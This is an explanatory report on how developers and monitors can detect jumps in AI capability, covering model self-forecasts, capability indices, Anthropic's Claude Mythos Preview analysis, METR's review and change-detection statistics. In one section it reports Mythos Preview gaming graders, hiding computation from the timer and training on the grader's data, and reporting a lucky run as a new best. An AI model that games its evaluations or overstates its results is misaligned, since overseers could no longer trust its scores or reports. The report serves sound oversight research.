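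To report its own improvement, a model needs to know which of its past answers were right. Kim and Moon gave models a list of up to 15 past answers to questions of the same kind. When the list showed which answers were right, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 22 percentage points to 12. Without that information it fell only to 19, so the models could hardly judge their accuracy from the answers alone.

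When given the marks, the more accurate models did about as well as they would have by repeating the success rate in the list. Ordinary software can calculate that rate and run a CUSUM on it, so although the model can report that it has improved, the improvement can be detected from the record alone.

### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model can forecast its performance well without knowing its own abilities, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. Kim and Moon compared each model's predictions with the average accuracy of other models. That average identified the harder of two kinds of task 94% of the time, while the open models' own predictions did so only 52% of the time. A model can also predict its overall accuracy correctly while badly misjudging individual skills. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but the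 task it expected to do worst on was one of its best.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated models' knowledge of themselves from their knowledge of AI in general by asking them about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". One of its nine tests measured accuracy on different exam subjects. When models saw the actual exam questions, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.43 for questions about themselves and 0.40 for questions about AI agents in general. The measured accuracy of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Most of the other tests concerned behaviour such as giving in to a user's pressure, and in those, too, asking about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour about as well as asking about the model itself.

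A model's rating of its own skill at a whole type of task is also unreliable. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The pattern of a model's predictions on unlabelled examples was a better guide to its likely success than its own rating.

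Kim and Moon found something similar with the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answers. Five ungraded questions per kind of task were enough for this probability to reveal some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, which its stated predictions barely reflected. The study compared kinds of task at one point in time, so it is still unclear whether the probability would also change when a model's ability does.

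Asking a model about effort may predict its failures better than asking about confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and several other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort ratings were often the best predictor of failure, especially on tasks that needed reasoning, and were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings. On tasks that mainly involved recalling facts, confidence and ability ratings predicted failure better.

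The researchers also had models think about these qualities before deciding whether to answer a hard question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of its answers right after considering its confidence and 39.4% after considering the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly benefited, because it seldom declined.

Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, whereas confidence had a much weaker and less consistent relationship with size. Reported effort might therefore fall after a jump in capability even if confidence stayed the same. But this comparison was between different models, and nobody has shown that effort ratings fall when a single model improves.

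### Training models to assess themselves

Training can improve self-assessment, but it can also damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They first measured each model's ability by having it attempt every problem five times.

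The simplest method trained models to output the correct decision, "solve" or "delegate". Afterwards, the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for reasoning their way to the correct decision, preserved essentially all of their original performance. Across eight comparisons, it changed whether a model could solve an individual problem in an average of 4.5% of cases, less than the 5.4% expected from chance differences between repeated tests.

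Here again, a model attempted about as many problems as it could solve but often misjudged which ones. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

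These models also learned something specific to themselves. On programming problems, their decisions followed their own success rates more closely than they followed those of another small model, OLMoE, even after the researchers accounted for the overlap between the two sets of rates. This is more encouraging than Kim and Moon's result, but comparison with a single small model is a weaker test than comparison with the average of many.

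However, the self-assessments can go out of date. When Yang and colleagues attached the decision-making of an 8-billion-parameter model to a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the combined system chose to solve 11 percentage points more problems than the smaller model could manage. As one model was trained with plain labels, its decisions moved closer to its original abilities while its real abilities got worse. Reinforcement learning avoided this, but it hardly changed the models' abilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a self-assessment would keep up with a large gain.

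*KnowRL* (2025) uses no outside labels. The model judges eight times whether a task is feasible, and training rewards it for being consistent. This could strengthen an accurate self-assessment, but it would also reward a model for consistently giving an out-of-date answer.

### What happens to self-assessment after an upgrade

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a capability jump. They trained seven open models on new facts and asked them before and after training whether they could answer particular questions. All seven became more accurate, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the self-assessments of six became worse at separating the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The largest drop was in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC, which measures this separation,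 fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Some models more often denied knowing answers that they would have got right, while larger Qwen models more often claimed to know answers that they got wrong. So the models' forecasts changed, but didn't reliably follow their new abilities. A monitor designed around a stable bias could miss a gain or raise a false alarm after this kind of update.

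Retraining the seven models on which questions they could now answer raised each one's AUROC above its original level. But someone had to measure the new abilities first to provide those labels, so the system can't discover a jump this way. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained the self-assessment on a series of copies saved while the model was learning. The same question might be too hard for an early copy but not for a later one, so the model had to learn to judge its current state instead of memorising one answer per question.

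Blandfort and Pawar found a similar lag when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so a model's new self-description partly matched how it had behaved before the training.

This evidence doesn't show whether a model's average forecast rises when the model becomes more capable but sees no results. No published experiment appears to test this directly. A developer could do so by training a model until its success rate on unseen tasks rises from 60% to 80%, saving copies along the way. Each copy would give its forecasts in new sessions, without seeing any scores, and then attempt the same tasks separately. If the average forecast rose by 10 points while success rose by 20, the forecasts would have reflected half of the gain. With 1,000 tasks, the measured gain in success would have a standard error of about 1.6 points if 25%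 of tasks changed from failure to success and 5% changed the other way.

The test would need a second model that went through a similar amount of training without becoming more capable, because any training might change how confident a model sounds. The developer should also ask every copy to forecast how well AI models in general would do. If those forecasts rose as much as the model's forecasts about itself, the model might have become more optimistic about AI without learning anything about itself. The developer could also give the model a useful tool without changing its weights, to see whether its forecasts reflect what the tool lets it do.

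### Whether text about older models makes new ones underrate themselves

A model learns mostly from text written before it existed, and much of the discussion of AI in that text is about weaker systems. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models get their general picture of AI assistants from such text. If so, a new model might underestimate its abilities because its estimates reflect its predecessors' limitations. That would fit Kim and Moon's results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

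Other results fit less well. GPT-6.1 Terra is also recent, but its overall prediction was almost exactly right. Most of the open models overestimated themselves. In Blandfort and Pawar's exam test, models also predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. Developers may simply have trained some models to be more modest.

No published study seems to have isolated how outdated descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's forecasts of its own abilities. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same material, but adding accurate, current information about what models can do to one copy's descriptions of AI. If the two copies were equally capable but the one with the older descriptions gave lower forecasts, those descriptions would be the likely cause. For a monitor, this underestimation would be another stable bias, as long as the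 developer didn't update the descriptions at the same time as the model's abilities.

### Whether models can detect changes inside themselves

A model could in principle notice a jump without seeing results if it could detect that training had changed it. Some evidence suggests that models can describe what training has taught them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure, without having been trained to say so. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to begin its replies to certain prompts with particular words. It then learned to predict those words when asked, without training on such questions.

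Both examples involve a habit that the model can name. A model can know that it writes insecure code without knowing whether it now solves 60% or 80% of its tasks. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models to report their own behaviour more accurately. Its tests don't show whether the improvement came from access to internal states or from better general knowledge of how language models behave.

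In other experiments, researchers disturb a model's internal activity while it runs and test whether it can detect the change. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect an earlier disturbance, although the signal often didn't show in its ordinary answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found such abilities in models with as few as 2 to 3 billion parameters and improved them through training. By contrast, none of the eight open models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) beat chance when asked whether something had altered their computation. A simple classifier could detect the disturbance from the models' internal activity, so the information was present but didn't reach their answers. After special training, one model could report the disturbance almost perfectly.

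A model can probably detect a disturbance more easily than an upgrade. A disturbance disrupts the model's normal processing, whereas an upgrade replaces the weights that define what is normal.

*Imprint Reader* (2026) avoids this problem by training a separate "reader" to interpret changes in the weights directly, using requests as general as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced". A developer who keeps the old weights could use such a tool to find out what an update taught the model and then choose suitable tests. The reader's description wouldn't show how much the success rate had risen.

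### Using another model's forecasts

If an operator doesn't know whether a new model's forecasts of success will rise with its ability, a frozen copy of the old model can make the forecasts instead, since they won't be affected by the new model's gains. If the old model's forecasts stay the same while the new model succeeds more often, either the new model has become more capable or something outside it has changed, such as the grader. The old model doesn't have to attempt the tasks, so this also works for tasks that can only be done once.

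The forecaster could be a different model rather than an earlier version of the same system, as long as that model stays fixed and its forecasts separate easy tasks from hard ones. This could work because much of what makes a task hard is common to all models. The operator would first compare the forecasts with the old system's results to learn what success rate to expect for each forecast.

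## What happened when developers looked for jumps in their own models?

A company that trains AI models has most of what it needs to detect a jump. It keeps the old models, knows their scores on many tests and knows when each set of weights changed. But it has few observations. A monitor may record an agent attempting 20 tasks a day, while a developer that wants to know whether its progress has sped up gets only one new data point per model, which may mean a handful a year.

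The tests also change, because models soon pass nearly everything on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and developers move on to a harder one. Few benchmarks give useful scores for both the oldest and the newest models, so researchers track progress over several years by combining many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index.

### How to fit a capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

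score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, applied here to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

The researchers know only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding 1 to every C and D leaves the predictions the same, so the scores don't determine where zero is. They don't determine how large a unit is either. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

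On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which barely separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, it would predict 6% and 61%. Each benchmark distinguishes well between models over only part of the scale, and models tested on several benchmarks link the parts.

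One number can't describe a model fully. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The scale is also least certain at the top, which is a more serious problem for detecting jumps. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how hard those benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then get a capability score that is too high.

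### A detector tested on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for acceleration. It fits two straight lines to capability over time, using mainly frontier models, those more capable than any earlier model. The detector selects the date where the lines meet, called the breakpoint. It reports an acceleration if the slope ratio, the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold.

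To test the detector, the researchers simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then began to grow twice as fast. When all the models sped up and noise was moderate, the detector detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

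The detector also raised many false alarms. In simulations where progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. In that case, if one record in ten contained a real doubling, only about 23% of alarms would be correct.

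One reason is that the threshold applies to the size of the estimated change, not the strength of the evidence for it. Two noisy scores close together in time can produce a slope ratio of 4 by luck. Searching for the best breakpoint makes this worse, since the more breakpoints the method tries, the more likely it is to find a bend by chance. CUSUM avoids the first problem because its sum grows only as fast as the evidence. Ho and colleagues call their own method ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, the branch of statistics that includes quickest detection, might work better.

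On real data, the detector put the breakpoint in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. The researchers had set the threshold at 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on another measure, the length of task that models can complete. Ho and colleagues published their result about 20 months after the breakpoint, so it shows that the change is visible in hindsight but not how soon a monitor could have found it.

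Epoch AI used a different approach in its April 2026 analysis linking faster progress to reasoning models. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked which one best predicted the following months. The curves ranged from steady growth to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

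The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which made a change hard to detect. But the difference from the other three measures may be real. Those consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning. An acceleration in a capability index may therefore be an acceleration in tasks of that kind.

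### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the slope ratio to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had just trained. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, introduced AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. AECI uses scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its numbers aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic calculated the ratio of growth after a breakpoint to growth before it, using more than one breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign if AI itself is the cause, and moving the breakpoint by one model takes the ratio from below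 two to above it.

The higher figure depends almost entirely on two models, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. On the company's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Eight points in 61 days is about 48 a year, three times the old rate, so Anthropic must have used other dates, more exact scores or another way of fitting the line to get 67. The interval is so short that if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the new rate would have been only about twice the old one.

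Errors in the scores matter just as much. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If that is a 95% range and Anthropic's scores are equally uncertain, the standard error is about 1.7 points for each score and about 2.5 points for the difference between two scores. Over 61 days, that is an error of about 15 points a year in the slope. The two scores would then be consistent with any slope ratio from 1.2 to 4.9. Anthropic's larger set of benchmarks may make its scores more precise, but two models are too few to support a figure like 4.3.

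Comparing Mythos Preview with the whole earlier trend is more informative. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

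This looks more like a one-off jump than an acceleration, but Opus 4.7 is weak evidence for that. Mythos Preview may have been larger than any Opus model, in which case the two belong to different series. They also came out too close together for either to have helped much with the research behind the other. The slope ratio didn't change because it counts only models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. So a model that falls back to the old trend can't lower the ratio.

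Suppose the old trend is 15.7 points a year, a developer sets a new record every three months, and scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the growth rate doubles, the first new model should score about 3.9 points above the old trend line and the second about 7.9. On average, the first provides 0.9 nats of evidence of the change and the second 3.4. A developer willing to accept a false alarm every 20 models, or five years, needs about ln 20 = 3.0 nats, so it would usually notice the change after the second model, six months after it began. It would need longer if it had to estimate the old trend from only eight models.

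Under the same assumptions, a single model 5.8 points above the line provides at most 1.9 nats, which is too little for an alarm. If scores varied by only 2 points, it would provide up to 4.2 nats, which is enough. Eight models are too few to show which figure for the variation is more accurate.

### Who or what caused the rise

Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but progress can also speed up because a developer hires more people or buys more computers. Even if Anthropic had been certain that progress had accelerated, it wouldn't have known whether AI was the cause. It therefore uses the index mainly to rule the loop out, reasoning that AI can't be causing an acceleration if overall progress hasn't accelerated. If progress has accelerated, people have to investigate why.

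That reasoning could miss the start of a feedback loop. Suppose AI begins adding five points a year to a developer's progress just as another source, such as growth in computing power, starts adding five points less. The index would keep rising at the old rate. A slope ratio below 2 also rules out little when its margin of error extends well above 2.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the rise came from human research and not from AI assistance, but gave few details. It relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its senior researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with the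 employees, but did not do so. It said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

In another survey, Anthropic staff said they felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it, or to make clear that the survey meant little. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, estimated that a fourfold speed-up in staff's work would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain. They differ on how much progress is limited by experiments having to wait for computing power.

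METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its wording. The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself.

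### When the tests are too easy

Anthropic used to show more simply that its models couldn't speed up research much, by giving them research tasks they failed. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the best human results on all of these tasks. The company stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished recent models from one another.

Tasks without a maximum score still showed differences, but these were hard to interpret. In one task, the model has to make a program run faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview 399-fold. However, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental software around it, so changing that software improved the result more than replacing the model did.

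METR's test of Mythos Preview ran into a similar limit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. It could estimate only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tests contained too few longer tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the test could show that the model had improved, but it couldn't distinguish a rise to 16 hours from a rise to 60.

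Some high scores came from cheating. In one task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a part of the program that the grader didn't time. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic removed the affected runs after checking the transcripts. Its tests had also mistakenly limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text when they could handle a million, which could have made them look less capable. The company reran the tests for Opus 4.6 after finding the error.

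Mythos Preview also misjudged its own progress in ordinary work. A user asked it to make a program faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. It noted a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded one lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. An agent that tracks its best result instead of its typical one can report steady improvement even when its abilities haven't changed.

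### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether a developer's progress had sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

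The records included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline, without the distortion caused by delayed announcements.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but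 they wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would cast doubt on the comparison with them.

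After Mythos Preview, METR still didn't know whether the trend had changed lastingly or had only jumped once. Brinsa explains that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. Every additional model makes the two easier to tell apart, because after an acceleration each new model lies further above the old trend line.

The result was close to Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's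 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The margin of error is so wide that it matters little whether the estimate is 1.9 or 2.1. If METR's main interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Readers would learn more from that probability than from whether the best estimate fell above or below the threshold.

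The threshold also applies only to the acceleration that AI causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement very uncertain. With a ratio of 1.9, that share would mean AI alone had raised the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.7. At the same share, AI's contribution would reach a factor of 2 if the overall ratio were 2.25, which is within METR's interval.

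*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview better than it fits the later models. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave these answers little weight.

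Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

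If growth changed around October 2025, it took about six months for Anthropic to first publish an unusual value of the index, which it attributed to human research. METR's estimate came out 13 months after the change. Part of that delay wasn't statistical, because METR only began its work in August 2026.

### The argument over pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should share their models' log-perplexity, another name for the prediction loss described earlier, as measured after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, so the measure can reveal an improvement before the developer has turned the model into a working assistant.

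According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. The loss can therefore show that a model has improved without showing what it can now do.

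Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 7.1. Because the first slope is so close to zero, small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. If the loss had really been falling by 0.03 a year in the first period, the ratio would be 5.2, still well above the ratios of about 2 that the capability indices gave over longer periods.

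The shape of OpenAI's curve might be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected it came from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, because OpenAI had little text that its models had never seen. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the figures allow for that.

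The main objection is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from that article, show how much can change while the loss stays the same.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
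|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's models would take more than a year and a half to gain that much at their pre-Mythos rate of 13.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

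A detector that tracked only pretraining loss would therefore have missed most of the rise in 2024. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. The loss began to fall quickly in 2026, which would have given the detector a strong signal. A developer can watch both measures, since running two detectors instead of one raises the evidence each needs by only about 0.7 nats (ln 2).

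Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable. Each company measures its loss on its own code, and Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a text equally well overall but one divides it into 30% more tokens, its loss per token will be 0.58 when the other's is 0.76. Kaplan therefore compares only how fast the losses fall. That is enough to detect a change within one company, provided the company keeps the same text and the same way of dividing it into tokens.

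### What each alarm leads to

The detectors also differ in what happens after an alarm. No one is required to act if Epoch AI's index speeds up, and Ho and colleagues recommend their detector only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look. Its 38% false-positive rate would make it unsuitable for triggering a more demanding response.

When the slope ratio is high, Anthropic investigates, and its responsible scaling officer then makes a judgement based largely on how staff use the model. Other evidence prompted the company's strongest responses to Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours testing its behaviour before giving staff wide access on 24 February, the first time it had arranged such a review. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems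 and web browsers, and Anthropic then limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Its safety policy didn't require that restriction, though it did require the company to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its assessment of the risks.

Pachocki's proposal would have much stronger consequences. Developers would agree on limits, based on the loss and other measurements, and would not train models beyond a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The limits depend on the level of the loss, not on how fast it changes, so they don't require a breakpoint or an estimate of the old trend and avoid most of the statistical problems of the slope ratio.

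However, a limit gives developers a reason to improve whatever it doesn't measure. Kaplan warns that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another Anthropic concern, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

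Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR, with 11 weeks of access to a developer's records, could estimate that speedup only to within a factor of about two.

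## Can a detector catch a gain that builds up gradually?

A developer knows when it put new weights into use. But an agent that keeps notes may get slightly better every day for months, leaving no single change for its monitor to detect. Whether the monitor detects such a gradual gain depends mostly on its baseline, the record it compares new results against.

### A slow rise against a fixed baseline

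Suppose the operator sets the baseline once and keeps it. The monitor tracks a score whose random variation has a standard deviation of 1, and from some moment the average score rises by c standard deviations with every task. After t tasks, the average is ct above the baseline. If the scores follow a bell curve, each task then gives (ct)²/2 nats of evidence, so the total after T tasks is about

c²T³ / 6

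The total grows with the cube of time because each task gives more evidence than the one before. It reaches ln γ, the usual requirement for an alarm, after about

T = (6 ln γ / c²)^(1/3)

The table shows the results for a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks.

| Rise per task (standard deviations) | Delay (tasks) | Total rise at the alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 |
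| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 |
| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 |

A rise that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, but it is less than half as large when the alarm comes. For an agent with a 60% success rate, the standard deviation of a single pass/fail result is 49 percentage points. At 20 tasks a day, the middle row therefore describes an agent that gains about one point a day. The monitor would detect this rise after 19 days, when the success rate had reached about 79%. If the agent gained only a tenth of a point a day, detection would take 88 days, but the success rate would have reached only about 69%.

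These are idealised estimates. They assume that the monitor knows the slope and the baseline exactly, and that the results are independent.

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about the number of observations it takes for the expected evidence to reach ln γ. A CUSUM achieves this delay if it tests every possible starting point for the rise within a recent window. The window has to be at least as long as the delay, so a 200-task window is too short for a rise that takes 381 tasks to detect.

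The slope is rarely known in advance, but a wrong guess increases the detection delay only moderately. If the monitor is set to detect a rise of 0.001 standard deviations per task and the true rise is 0.01, the delay increases from 82 tasks to about 101, because a slower rise that began earlier still fits the results fairly well. If it is set to detect 0.01 and the true rise is 0.001, the delay increases from 381 tasks to about 551. Liang and colleagues also analyse a detector that estimates the unknown slope from the data, and *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) covers the case where only a set of possible changes in the results is known.

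Errors in the baseline matter more for slow rises, because the monitor has to detect a smaller difference. With 200 baseline tasks, the standard error of the average is 0.07 standard deviations, which is large compared with a rise of 0.18. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows that a baseline of fixed size limits the power of any detector whose false-alarm guarantee holds for any distribution of scores. An operator who expects slow gains should therefore collect a large baseline before the agent starts learning.

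### Why an adaptive baseline can miss the same rise

Suppose the monitor compares each result with the average of the previous 200 tasks. Those results are about 100 tasks old on average. If the score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per task, the system looks only 0.1 standard deviations better than its recent past, no matter how long the rise continues.

A CUSUM designed for a jump of one standard deviation accumulates evidence only when the score averages more than half a standard deviation above the baseline. Here each task lowers the sum by 0.4 nats on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. The agent's success rate could rise from 60% to 95% in five weeks while the monitor registered only a five-point improvement over the last few days. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM would detect the rise after roughly 500 tasks, even though it is designed for a sudden jump.

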